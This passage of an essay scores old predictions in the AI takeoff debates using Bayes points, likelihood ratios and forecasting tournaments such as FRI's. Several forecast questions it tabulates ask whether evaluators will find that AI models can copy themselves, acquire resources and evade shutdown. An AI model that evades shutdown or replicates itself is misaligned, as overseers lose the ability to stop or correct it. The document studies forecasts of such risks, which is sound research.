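
The size of the award, and perhaps who gets it, depends on which of Hanson's sentences you score. He hedged the one above with an "if". Davis quoted a bolder one, in which Hanson said that AIs able to use Cyc should be feasible well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing. Language models learn from ordinary writing, so Hanson got the order wrong, and he should lose more points for this sentence. But in the same passage about Lenat, Hanson endorsed the idea that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. If you score that claim, language models look like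 evidence for Hanson, because they improved by reading an enormous amount of text.

One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* awarded the Cyc question to Hanson for a different reason. He thought that hand-written knowledge and algorithms were still the only route to general AI, and that language models were impressive toys that could not reason. On that view, everyone should have expected Cyc's commercial obscurity. He also reversed the other two clear verdicts. His position has become much harder to hold since a general language model won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, but it shows that people have to agree on what counts as progress before they can say who predicted it.

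### Sharing improvements

The reviewer thought Hanson was entirely right about whether improvements to one AI project would help others. Yudkowsky had written that if takeoff happened in a world like that of 2008, in which every attempt at general AI had an incompatible design, "any self-improvements will definitely stay put, not spread". Hanson answered that new technologies usually start out in a wide variety of styles and then converge on one. AI did converge, and most leading systems now use the transformer, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A better transformer helps with speech, text and images.

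Yudkowsky's prediction is conditional, like Hanson's on Cyc, and its condition turned out to be false, so strictly it was not tested. Reducing the award to zero on those grounds seems too generous to him, because he had used the variety of designs as a reason to expect a local takeoff, and Hanson had told him that the variety would not last.

A more serious objection is that the reviewer may have scored the wrong event. One commenter thought Yudkowsky meant an AI that finds a better way to think, not engineers who find a better design. In a neural network, the way of thinking is stored in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a change to one network's weights is nearly useless to another. A second commenter would also have scored this prediction for Yudkowsky, because companies mostly train each new model from scratch and throw away the old one, which should greatly surprise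 anyone who believed Hanson.

Others replied that engineers do move knowledge between networks. They can average the weights of two language models that shared the first part of their training, or attach a trained image model to a trained text model. One commenter asked whether someone could make a translator by joining an English-only model to a Japanese-only model, using less than 1% of the computation used to train them. Another said this was impossible, so fifteen years after the debate they had a question about sharing that an experiment could answer.

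### Computing power and algorithms

Yudkowsky expected better algorithms to matter much more than computing power. He roughly estimated that a mind about as smart as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996. Hanson wrote that "AI successes come when hardware costs fall enough to implement old methods more vigorously".

The reviewer considered this the most important of the clear verdicts and gave it to Hanson. People usually date the rise of modern AI to AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Its basic methods were already known, but its makers ran them on graphics chips, which let them train a far larger network in about a week. The computation used in large training runs then doubled about every six months until 2020. The reviewer wrote that someone who had believed Yudkowsky would have found this extremely surprising.

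The verdict depends heavily on what you measure, as the reviewer's own figures in the comments show. Between 2012 and 2020, better algorithms cut the computation needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44, while the price of computation fell by less. Companies also spent far more, so the computation in a single training run grew more than 10,000-fold. Algorithmic progress therefore outpaced the fall in prices but was far smaller than the growth in computation used. Hanson's sentence is about falling prices. Hanson was right that old methods would succeed on more powerful hardware, but he didn't mention the increase in spending, which accounted for most of the growth in computation.

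The factor of 44 is also uncertain. One commenter objected that it measures progress on a single task and greatly overstates how much algorithms have improved in general. Another cited estimates for computer vision in which the computation used grows about fourfold a year, while better algorithms cut the amount needed by a factor of 1.3 to 10. Within that range, algorithms could contribute either less or more than the growth in computation.

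Yudkowsky's claim about desktops could also still be true if it was about what is possible rather than what researchers would do. He has since said that AI depends on huge amounts of computation because of researchers' cognitive limitations, which leaves open that somebody smarter could manage with an old desktop. The reviewer found this reply all too characteristic. However, a claim about what ideal programmers could do gives hardly any probability to what actual programmers did from 2012 to 2020, so it can't earn points from those years.

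A commenter made a better case for Yudkowsky by asking whether a shipment of modern chips or the paper that introduced the transformer would have helped researchers more in 2008. The commenter thought the paper would have. The reviewer agreed, but asked what important AI system had ever worked without a lot of computation.

### Human knowledge: AlphaGo Zero and GPT-4

The reviewer declined to give a clear verdict on whether AI would need the knowledge people have accumulated over centuries. Hanson thought it would. He said that if you gave some humans better-designed brains and left them isolated in a forest, "we're still going to outcompete them", because we have so much more to build on. Shortly before, Yudkowsky had argued that humans' mental architecture let them overtake animals that had a head start of millions of years. He expected a good enough architecture to make most human knowledge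 unnecessary.

In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level in days without being trained on any human games. Yudkowsky pointed out that it had discarded centuries of human Go theory and played better as a result, and said this looked much more like his hypothesis than Hanson's. Hanson called it a very small piece of evidence, because his view had always allowed narrow tools to progress quickly without human knowledge.

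Hanson's reply is about the size of the likelihood ratio. Suppose his view gave a 60% chance that some program would master a game like Go this way, and Yudkowsky's gave 80%. Yudkowsky would then gain 0.42 bits over Hanson. If Hanson's view gave it only 10%, Yudkowsky would gain 3 bits. The book does not establish which figure is closer to what Hanson's view implied.

GPT-4, the most capable language model when the review appeared, favors Hanson instead. OpenAI trained it on a large share of everything people have written, and developers of such models worry about running out of good text. The reviewer wrote that if language models matter more than AlphaGo Zero for future general intelligence, "Hanson probably gets some fractional number of Bayes points". If they don't, Yudkowsky might get the fraction. The reviewer thought neither man had been clear enough to claim that events supported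 him.

The commenters disagreed here too. One would have given the point to Hanson, because the most useful systems rely heavily on imitating human experts, and game-playing programs were a known exception even in 2008. Another thought AlphaGo Zero mattered more, because it had taken off within its own small domain, whereas a model that only imitates people may never far surpass them.

Both results may fit both views better than this argument suggests. GPT-4 supports the claim that AI needs human knowledge, but the claim that matters for takeoff is that this need will slow AI down. GPT-4 is evidence against that second claim, because it absorbed more text in months of training than a person could read in many lifetimes. Yudkowsky had anticipated this after AlphaGo Zero, when he wrote that Hanson's defense would need AIs to be unable to absorb human knowledge quickly.

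### From verdicts to a total

The reviewer thought five claims were fairly easy to call. Two of them, about sharing knowledge and sharing improvements between AIs, are similar enough to count as one, and Yudkowsky's win on brain emulations was small enough to leave out. If you accept the remaining verdicts, on Cyc, sharing and computing power, you can work out who is ahead by giving each a likelihood ratio. If a weak verdict has a ratio of 1.5 and a strong one 5, and the three are independent, the total ratio in Hanson's favor is his ratio for sharing times his ratio for computing power, divided by Yudkowsky's ratio for Cyc.

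| Cyc (for Yudkowsky) | Sharing (for Hanson) | Compute (for Hanson) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 for Hanson |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 for Hanson |
| 1.5 | 5 | 5 | 16.7 for Hanson |
| 5 | 1.5 | 5 | 1.5 for Hanson |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.2 for Yudkowsky |

The same three verdicts can put Hanson four bits ahead or Yudkowsky more than one bit ahead, depending on which row of ratios you use. You can't tell from the 700 pages which one to use, and there is no reason to think the true ratios lie between 1.5 and 5.

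The reviewer also said it would be odd not to count compute as a little more important than Cyc. If "more important" means a larger ratio, the last row is impossible, and Hanson must be ahead on these three claims by at least his points for sharing. So you can sometimes tell who is ahead by ranking the awards without measuring them, but you still need numbers to know by how much.

The ranking helps only if the verdicts are right. If the commenters who judged Yudkowsky right about sharing are correct, he wins two of the three verdicts, and equal likelihood ratios put him ahead.

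The result also depends on which claims are scored. In the comments on Jotto999's post, Christiano gave his own scores for the same debate. He thought Yudkowsky had clearly won on how optimistic to be about AI progress, and had done unusually well in expecting general methods to beat separate engineering for each domain. But Yudkowsky had also expected that a small group could take over the world with AI, and Christiano thought that looked even less plausible now that AI projects cost billions of dollars. Overall, he preferred Yudkowsky's 2008 view to Hanson's. The reviewer concluded the opposite, though the two agree about much of the evidence.

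### What probability is "not surprised"?

One solution would be to translate the debaters' words into probabilities. The Olympiad bet is a rare chance to check such a translation, because Yudkowsky first wrote that he "would not be surprised at all" by a win in 2024, and then gave a probability of at least 16% for a win by the end of 2025.

A reader who had only the words "I would not be surprised" might easily have guessed that Yudkowsky meant 50%. Against Christiano's 8%, that would have earned Yudkowsky at least 2.6 bits for the gold medal, while his stated 16% earned him one. The phrase is consistent with 16%, since things with that probability happen all the time. But it gives only a lower limit on a probability, and that limit differs from person to person.

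Intelligence analysts ran into this problem in 1951, when a report called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". The CIA analyst Sherman Kent recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Andrew and Michael Mauboussin surveyed about 1,700 people and reported in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2018 that most people's figures for "a real possibility" also fell between 20% and 80%. If the event happened, a forecaster who had called it "a real possibility" could score anything from one bit to three against a rival who had said 10%.

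Confident words can cause even larger errors. Yudkowsky wrote that improvements would "definitely" stay put. If that meant 95%, he gave 5% to their spreading, and if it meant 80%, he gave 20%. If Hanson gave 80% to their spreading, the likelihood ratio in Hanson's favor is 16 on the first reading and 4 on the second. People often say "definitely" for emphasis, so a scorer who takes it literally may overstate the evidence against Yudkowsky by two bits.

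### Do unnumbered successes count?

Jotto999 is the reader who answered Yudkowsky's claims about his record with "Log score or it didn't happen". Jotto999's post *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* compares Yudkowsky to a pundit who keeps warning that a recession may be coming, says nobody can know when, and takes credit whenever the market falls. The post argues that forecasters earn credit only if they register their forecasts in advance, word them so that people will agree on whether the event happened, attach probabilities, and make enough forecasts to rule out luck.

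Critics replied that almost nobody publishes enough numerical forecasts to meet this standard, so applying it discards most of what we know about people's judgment. One critic cited Linus Pauling, who did brilliant work in chemistry and later made bad arguments for huge doses of vitamin C. Neither involved a probability distribution over future events, but both surely tell you something about when to trust him. Rob Bensinger, who took part in the same discussion, said that he handles evidence without numbers by making a smaller update and moving on. He added that almost all of his knowledge came from small updates anyway.

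Yudkowsky offered a test case himself. In April 2022, after Metaculus forecasters had moved their date for a weak form of general AI about five years earlier, he asked on Twitter what the forecast would look like in three more years. A month later, the date moved earlier by about the same amount. He claimed this as a successful advance prediction because his question had implied that the forecast would keep moving in that direction.

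Eli Tyre, another LessWrong user, answered that if the forecast hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said he had only asked a question, and everyone would have forgotten it. A user called artifex added that the prediction was easy, and gave an 80% chance that the median would move at least five years earlier again at some point in the next three years. If ordinary forecasters would also have said 80% in April, even someone who was certain could earn a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.8, or 0.32 bits. The median later moved from 2036 to 2043 and back to 2038, so large swings were not unusual.

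Tyre's objection can also be put into numbers. Suppose people would judge a vague prediction a success 90% of the time if its author has real insight, and 70% of the time if he has none, because it can be read in so many ways. A success then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, in favor of insight, and ten independent successes would multiply the odds by about 12. But a failure has a ratio of 0.1/0.3, which divides the odds by 3 and cancels more than four successes. Successful predictions made without probabilities can therefore be evidence of insight, but only if someone has also kept a record of the failures.

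Memory is an unreliable record of old predictions. Yudkowsky later recalled having argued to Hanson that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and he cited GPT-3's generality as support. The reviewer searched the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and could not find the argument. Yudkowsky may have made it elsewhere, but nobody can score a prediction without its original wording.

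Some important insights are hard to state precisely even at the time. Donald Hobson gave the example of someone in 1970 who says more progress will come in computers than in rockets. The person is plainly right, yet any exact test might fail to capture what they meant. Jotto999 suggested using several tests, such as the share of the economy devoted to each and the number of people who own a computer or have flown in a rocket. This seems like the best answer available, because a mistake in one test matters less when there are others.

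Occasionally a claim without a probability is clear enough for later evidence to count against it. In 2022 a user called habryka, arguing against Christiano, guessed that teams of about ten people would continue to advance AI. Ten months later, Davis counted 290 names on OpenAI's list of contributors to GPT-4. Habryka agreed that this was "definitely counterevidence", though he had expected big teams to make advances too. He said he had moved away from his hypothesis over the past year.

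## Asking each camp for its conditional probabilities

If somebody had asked Yudkowsky for a number in 2008, readers would not have to guess what he meant by "definitely". The most useful numbers are conditional. Before an event, you ask a believer in each view how likely the event is if that view is right, and how likely it is if the rival view is right. Christiano's 8% for Olympiad gold combined these two probabilities, and people could separate them only because he had also said how gold would change his mind. Asking for both directly is simpler.

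Two people each answer two questions, which gives four numbers. Suppose the event is a sudden jump in some AI ability, and they give these hypothetical answers.

| | If the slow view is right | If the fast view is right | Ratio if the jump happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believer in slow takeoff | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Believer in fast takeoff | 15% | 25% | 1.67 |

If the jump happens, the slow believer should, by his own answers, multiply his odds of a fast takeoff by 5, while the fast believer should multiply hers by only 1.67. The usual Bayes point uses the probability each camp gives a jump under its own view, 25% for fast and 10% for slow, which makes the ratio 2.5. All three ratios favor the fast view, so the two people would disagree only about how strongly the jump supports it. They could also see before the event that they understand the fast view differently, since he thinks a jump is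 twice as likely under it as she does.

### Reputational bets

The psychologist Philip Tetlock put questions of this kind to political experts and called the results reputational bets. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) follows the forecasts of 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. In a reputational bet, an expert says how confident she is in her own view of the forces at work, how likely an outcome is if that view is right, and how likely it is if a rival view is right. These answers determine how confident she should be in her view once she learns the outcome. Tetlock then compared this with how confident she actually was.

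Experts whose predictions failed usually changed their beliefs too little. Tetlock divided experts into hedgehogs, who rely on one main way of analyzing events, and foxes, who use many. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's book, Collins reports that foxes who were surprised by a result changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount Bayes' theorem prescribed, and hedgehogs by 19%. In some exercises, hedgehogs changed their beliefs in the wrong direction.

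Suppose an expert is 70% confident in her view. She says an outcome has a 20% chance of happening if she is right and a 60% chance if her rival is right. If it happens, her confidence should fall to about 44%. If she made the same share of the required change as Tetlock's foxes did, it would fall to 55%, and with the hedgehogs' share it would fall only to 65%. At 65%, she is treating the outcome as 0.33 bits of evidence for her rival's view, although her own probabilities imply 1.58 bits.

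Experts had ways to explain why a lost bet should not count. CXO Advisory, which summarizes the book for investors, lists three: the forecast was only off on timing, the predicted outcome nearly happened, or the expert had bad luck. Someone who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power, for example, could say that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 almost succeeded. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, found that experts rejected the idea that history had nearly gone another way when it undermined their theory, and accepted it when it rescued a forecast. Both tendencies were strongest in experts who preferred simple, settled answers.

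Either side of the takeoff debate could use these excuses. Someone who expects a sudden end to ordinary life can always say that it hasn't happened yet. The AI silver medal in 2024 would have been an obvious close call to cite if Christiano had not ruled that out in advance.

An expert who thinks her timing may be off can allow for this in her forecast. Suppose she gives an event an 80% probability of happening by 2025 if her view is right, and her rival gives it 30%. If it doesn't happen by then, she loses 1.8 bits. "It will still come" is no defense, because the 20% she gave to its not happening by 2025 already included delays. If she had thought a delay quite likely, she could have said 40% and lost only 0.2 bits, but she would then have gained only 0.4 bits instead of 1.4 if the event had happened on time. People who use the excuse afterward want the smaller loss of the 40% forecast,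 even though they made the 80% forecast and stood to gain more from it.

A better reason for updating slowly is that the expert gave her probabilities carelessly. Christiano accepted a version of this argument about the Olympiad bet. To be consistent, though, the expert would have to discount her wins as much as her losses.

The economist John Cochrane defended hedgehogs differently. According to Robin Hanson's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (Cato Unbound, 2011), Cochrane argued that nobody does well at the unconditional forecasts Tetlock studied, but that hedgehogs do well at conditional ones, such as how a big stimulus would change GDP. You can score such a forecast directly because anyone can see whether a government has passed a stimulus. A reputational bet instead conditions on an expert's theory being right, which nobody can observe directly, so a probability conditional on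 the theory becomes useful only when you compare it with the probability under a rival theory.

### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The largest attempt to find informative questions about AI in this way concerned risk, not takeoff speed. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Specialists thought AI was much more dangerous than superforecasters did. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

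FRI followed this with a smaller project in April and May 2023, described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024). It brought together eleven "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and eleven "concerned" participants, who were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, and asked each person for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12% during the project. The concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%, partly because governments had started to pay attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

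The main task was to find cruxes, near-term questions whose answers would change people's minds about the long-term risk. Participants and staff collected about 250 ideas. Participants then spent about ten minutes each on 33 of them and about an hour each on four. For each question, they gave the probability of a yes, usually by 2030, and the probability of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The researchers used these two probabilities and the person's overall forecast to calculate the probability of catastrophe if the answer was no.

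### Measuring how informative a question is

Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions in two ways. The value of information is how much a person expects the answer to teach her about catastrophe. If U is the catastrophe and C is a yes to the question, their published figures match this formula:

value of information = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

D(q, p) is the earlier formula for expected bits, where q is the person's belief after learning the answer and p is her belief before. Rosenberg and colleagues use base-10 logarithms, so their unit is Turing's ban.

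In their example, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid being shut down, and she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28% if that happened. To be consistent, she must lower it to 15.7% if it did not. Learning whether it did would give her 0.015 bits of information on average, while learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen would give her 0.72 bits. The question is therefore about 2% as informative as certainty about the catastrophe, which puts it near the top of the concerned group's list.

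The other measure, the value of discrimination, is how much two people expect their disagreement to shrink once they know the answer to a question. The best question by this measure was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the measure with the median pair, a skeptic called Blake and a concerned participant called Yael.

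| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of a yes from the evaluators | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe after a yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe after a no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

A yes would drive Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly move. They expect to agree slightly more only because a no, which would bring them closer, is more likely. Their combined forecasts give a yes about a 22% chance. Weighting the gap after each answer by that answer's probability gives an expected gap of 21.7 points, one point less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at 5.35%, or 1.2 points. They appear to have calculated that percentage from a log-score version of the gap and then applied it to the current 22.7 points.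 By either calculation, the best question that more than 20 people found in two months would leave about 95% of the disagreement in place.

Part of the reason is that someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that she will ever raise it to 1%. People may also learn little from seven years of evidence about the rest of the century. Rosenberg and colleagues allow that better questions may exist, and they did not ask how people would react to several surprising answers together, which might change their forecasts much more than any one answer would.

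The table below uses each group's median forecast to calculate the Bayes points awarded for four of the questions. The last column gives the expected reduction in disagreement for the median pair, which is different from the number of points at stake.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Skeptics | To the concerned if it happens | To the skeptics if it doesn't | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 4.6 bits | 0.4 bits | 5.35% |
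| The computation needed for the best results in some major field of AI falls 100-fold within a month | 15% | 2% | 2.9 bits | 0.2 bits | 1.43% |
| The US requires tests of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% | 3.0 bits | 2.2 bits | −0.03% |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 1.3 bits | 0.3 bits | 0.09% |

The question about testing laws would award more than two bits whatever the answer, yet it would not change the median participant's estimate of catastrophe in either group. Those bits would show which group was better at predicting American regulation, but they would not be evidence about AI risk. The question about growth, a popular topic in discussions of AI, was nearly as useless because many participants did not clearly connect growth with risk or thought that 4% would be unremarkable.

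The 100-fold fall in computation is the most relevant of the four to the takeoff debate, since a gain of that size in a month would be a clear discontinuity. Both groups would treat it as a sign that AI had begun to improve itself. But the 2.9 bits of evidence would favor the people who worry about AI, and they can believe in either kind of takeoff. In fact, one of the concerned group's most informative questions was whether three of five named researchers, including Christiano, would halve their estimates of the risk.

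### Whether accuracy tracks long-run views

Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers, including one about the Olympiad. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions and gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to the actual results on four AI benchmarks. MATH tests models on competition mathematics, MMLU on exam questions from many subjects, and QuALITY on long passages of text.

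| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Award to the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 1.2 bits |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 1.8 bits |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 1.1 bits |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 1.9 bits |

For the gold medal, the likelihood ratio is 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7 in the experts' favor. If no AI had won, the superforecasters would have gained 0.1 bits. The experts' figure is close to Christiano's 8%. He lost one bit to Yudkowsky but would have gained 1.8 bits against the superforecasters, who made their forecasts several months after he did. (The two contests may have used different rules for what counts as gold.) The gap between experts and superforecasters was wider than the gap between Christiano and Yudkowsky, who are supposed to represent the takeoff debate.

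These awards give little reason to trust the experts about AI's long-term dangers as well. In the tournament, the median expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. FRI tested whether more accurate forecasters held different views about such risks, and found only correlations that were close to zero and not statistically significant. Over all the resolved questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Experts were too optimistic about green technology, for instance. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50, and the real price was $7.50.

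The missing correlation is weaker evidence than it may look. FRI's accuracy scores include questions about energy and weapons, which could hide a link between being right about AI and being worried about it. Many of the questions were also about rare events that did not occur or quantities that change slowly, so individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended current trends. But anyone who wants to use the Olympiad award as a reason to trust a camp about the distant future would still have to show that accuracy and worry about AI go together, and they do not seem to in the only large data set that contains both.

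### Forecasts that depend on the speed of progress

Since 2025, FRI has also run a regular survey of AI experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Its questions are more relevant to takeoff because they often ask what experts expect if AI progress by 2030 is slow, moderate or rapid. According to *Introducing LEAP*, AI in the rapid scenario outcompetes any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days and weeks, while in the slow scenario it remains a useful assistant.

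The answers can differ widely between scenarios. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked about a catastrophe in which AI leads to the deaths of more than 10% of people within five years. The median expert put its probability by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid, a ratio of 12.5. FRI describes the overall difference between the two scenarios as roughly fivefold. Another survey, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, gives median forecasts of 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 with slow progress and 500,000 with rapid progress.

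These forecasts are of little use for awarding Bayes points in the takeoff debate. The scenarios describe what AI can do by a certain date, so they separate short timelines from long ones, not slow takeoff from fast. Most of the outcomes above will also be known too late to help anyone choose between the views. And a median alone doesn't give a likelihood. If a million people died of the three diseases in 2050, you couldn't tell which scenario that favored without knowing how widely the experts had spread their forecasts around each median.

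Even the panel's probabilities for the scenarios are in dispute. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gives the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. A critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...*, objects that respondents had to choose among three scenarios and could not answer "none". The critic also argues that respondents were predicting which scenario panelists would pick as the best match, and that the institute misreported these predictions as the probabilities of the scenarios. If so, 23% is a poor prior for rapid progress, because panelists might pick that scenario as the closest match even if most of it had not come true.

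Other projects have similar limits. *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts*, by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (which campaigns on risks from advanced technology), built its questions around four scenarios for 2030, but only five or six people answered each question on average. A LEAP survey described in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covered AI research that speeds itself up, the mechanism behind most stories of fast takeoff. It recorded what experts expect to see, but not what they would expect to see under each view.

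A question written for the takeoff debate would ask how likely some event in the near future is, given a particular kind of takeoff. For example, if world output will complete a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling, how likely is it that the leading AI company's revenue triples next year, and how likely is it if world output won't? Forecasters say that a well-written question passes the clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what you meant. The condition in this example is Christiano's definition, which passes the test, whereas "if the fast view is right" would fail it. Gardner and Tetlock, in Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), called the difficulty of writing such questions formidable.

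### When the answers don't belong to a worldview

People are bad at stating their rivals' probabilities. Yudkowsky thought EfficientZero falsified Christiano's view, although Christiano gave such a jump a 10–20% chance. In FRI's collaboration, each group could summarize the other's arguments much as the other group would, yet some participants still complained of being misunderstood. You can understand an argument without knowing what probability its proponents assign to next year's events. This is a good reason to let each camp state its own probabilities and to use its guesses about the other's only to find misunderstandings.

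Sometimes a view doesn't imply a conditional probability. Researchers who study consciousness have run adversarial collaborations, in which supporters of several theories agree on experiments in advance. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, a paper from one of these collaborations, explains that an experiment often tests one theory directly, while the others need extra assumptions before they predict anything. Supporters of the other theories then have little confidence in those predictions. Yudkowsky's view also needs extra assumptions to answer most questions about benchmarks and revenue. If pressed, he could give a number, but it would depend mainly on assumptions that he could drop later without giving up fast takeoff.

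Two people can also disagree about what an answer would show. From Blake's and Yael's forecasts, you can calculate how much more likely each thinks the evaluators are to say yes if AI is going to cause a catastrophe than if it isn't. The ratio is 1.48 for Yael and 1.10 for Blake, so a yes would count for 0.56 bits to her and 0.14 to him, and they would disagree about the size of the award even after it happened. For some concerned participants the ratio is below 1, because they thought a yes might be good news, a sign that evaluators were catching dangerous abilities in time.

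Averaging over a group hides these differences and can produce a set of beliefs that nobody holds. On a quick version of the same question, the concerned group's median estimate of catastrophe was 20% after a yes and 12% after a no, and its median chance of a yes was 40%. Together, these medians imply about a 15% chance of catastrophe overall, yet the group's median was 25% at the start and 20% at the end. The three medians come from different people, so a likelihood ratio calculated from them would not be the ratio for any worldview.

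Individual experts' forecasts also mix worldviews. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) finds that roughly half the variation in its experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. A typical expert is thus unsure which of several futures is coming, and her forecast averages over them. To get a worldview's likelihood from them, an interviewer would have to ask each expert to assume the view was true, calculate that expert's ratio, and report the whole spread of ratios instead of dividing one group's median by another's.

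## Events that both camps expected

Careful probabilities for next year's events, conditional on each view of takeoff, can be almost the same. While takeoff is some way off, Yudkowsky and Christiano both forecast by extending current trends. In the transcript of their discussion, Yudkowsky says that world output will probably stay on trend until an AI leaves the human economy behind, because output tends to return to its path after a shock.

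Suppose a year of ordinary economic growth has a 97% chance on the fast view and a 95% chance on the slow view, because a gradual takeoff is a little more likely to show up in the statistics. An ordinary year is then 0.03 bits of evidence for the fast view, and it would take about 33 such years to add up to one Bayes point.

An event can also have a ratio near one because both camps think it unlikely. In a comment on *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Yudkowsky listed three events that seemed more likely in Christiano's world than in his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, a company spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model, and the world economy doubling in some four-year period before the world ends. Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, and he thought nobody would spend $10 trillion on a model until after people had faced the dangers of powerful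 AI. That left the four-year doubling, which is how he defines slow takeoff. He suggested betting on milder versions of the other events, such as a $1 billion training run, and said that worldviews are more often "modestly undermined" than falsified.

### Why the search for bets failed

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked hard for something to bet on, and one candidate was Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, which was new in 2021. Christiano expected its value to reach some starting point below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it improved sharply within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He offered to bet that Codex would not follow Christiano's smooth path. Christiano wanted to bet only about big jumps in value, because those would surprise him, while products that fail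 to make money surprised him no more than they did Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky then proposed a bet that Christiano would win if Codex's income grew as a smooth exponential and Yudkowsky would win if it looked jumpier. Neither knew how to measure jumpiness, and both saw reasons the bet would be unfair to Yudkowsky. Thousands of programmers would take up the tool at different times, which could smooth out its income even if its abilities jumped. Competition could also keep income low however much the tool improved.

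The share price of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, could not earn Christiano or Yudkowsky a point against the other, because only Christiano had a forecast. He thought that Nvidia was selling its chips at about ten times their cost and could not keep this up, so he expected its shares to do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. He had made the same bet the year before and lost, when his semiconductor shares rose 50% and Nvidia's rose 70%. Yudkowsky said that readers should be impressed if Christiano beat the market, and Christiano pointed out that the contest would then be between him and the market.

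By February 2022, Christiano had also looked for claims that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that Yudkowsky could make surprising predictions too. Christiano reported that they had found no "clean disagreements that would resolve before the end of days".

Both camps could expect the same early events because they disagree about what happens later. Yudkowsky compares self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if each neutron releases 0.999 new neutrons on average but grows exponentially if it releases 1.001. An AI just below the threshold might therefore look unremarkable. Christiano asked whether graphs of AI performance would at least look distinctive as AI approached what Yudkowsky calls the core of generality. Yudkowsky answered that the decisive technology might begin without a big jump on existing tasks and improve much faster on tasks that few people were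 watching.

### The growth bet

Christiano made one concrete offer about the economy, putting a 25% chance on four consecutive years of real economic growth above 10% before 2045. For the growth to count, both men would have to find the accounting plausible, and it would have to feel as if it came from automation rather than something like recovery after a pandemic. Four years of 10% growth compound to 46%, so this is an easier target than the doubling in Christiano's definition of slow takeoff.

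Yudkowsky gave no number in reply. If he had said 5%, Christiano would have gained 2.3 bits from four such years, and Yudkowsky would have gained 0.34 bits from their absence.

Yudkowsky would have had trouble collecting on the bet. Christiano could win as soon as the four years were over, but Yudkowsky could win early only if the world was about to end. Christiano suggested paying Yudkowsky once there was clearly no time left for four years of growth, for example if the economy grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. He admitted that these conditions were rather arbitrary. A later deadline would have raised Christiano's probability but made Yudkowsky wait longer. A higher growth rate might have fitted the dispute better, but it would have lowered Christiano's probability, and he expected to learn more from disagreements about more likely events.

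Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed a similar bet in 2021, on a single year of 10% growth. Christiano told Yudkowsky, "you don't get to win until doom". Yudkowsky said being declared right six months before the end would have some small value. Christiano cared a lot about those six months, but he thought the answer would probably be clear by then without a bet.

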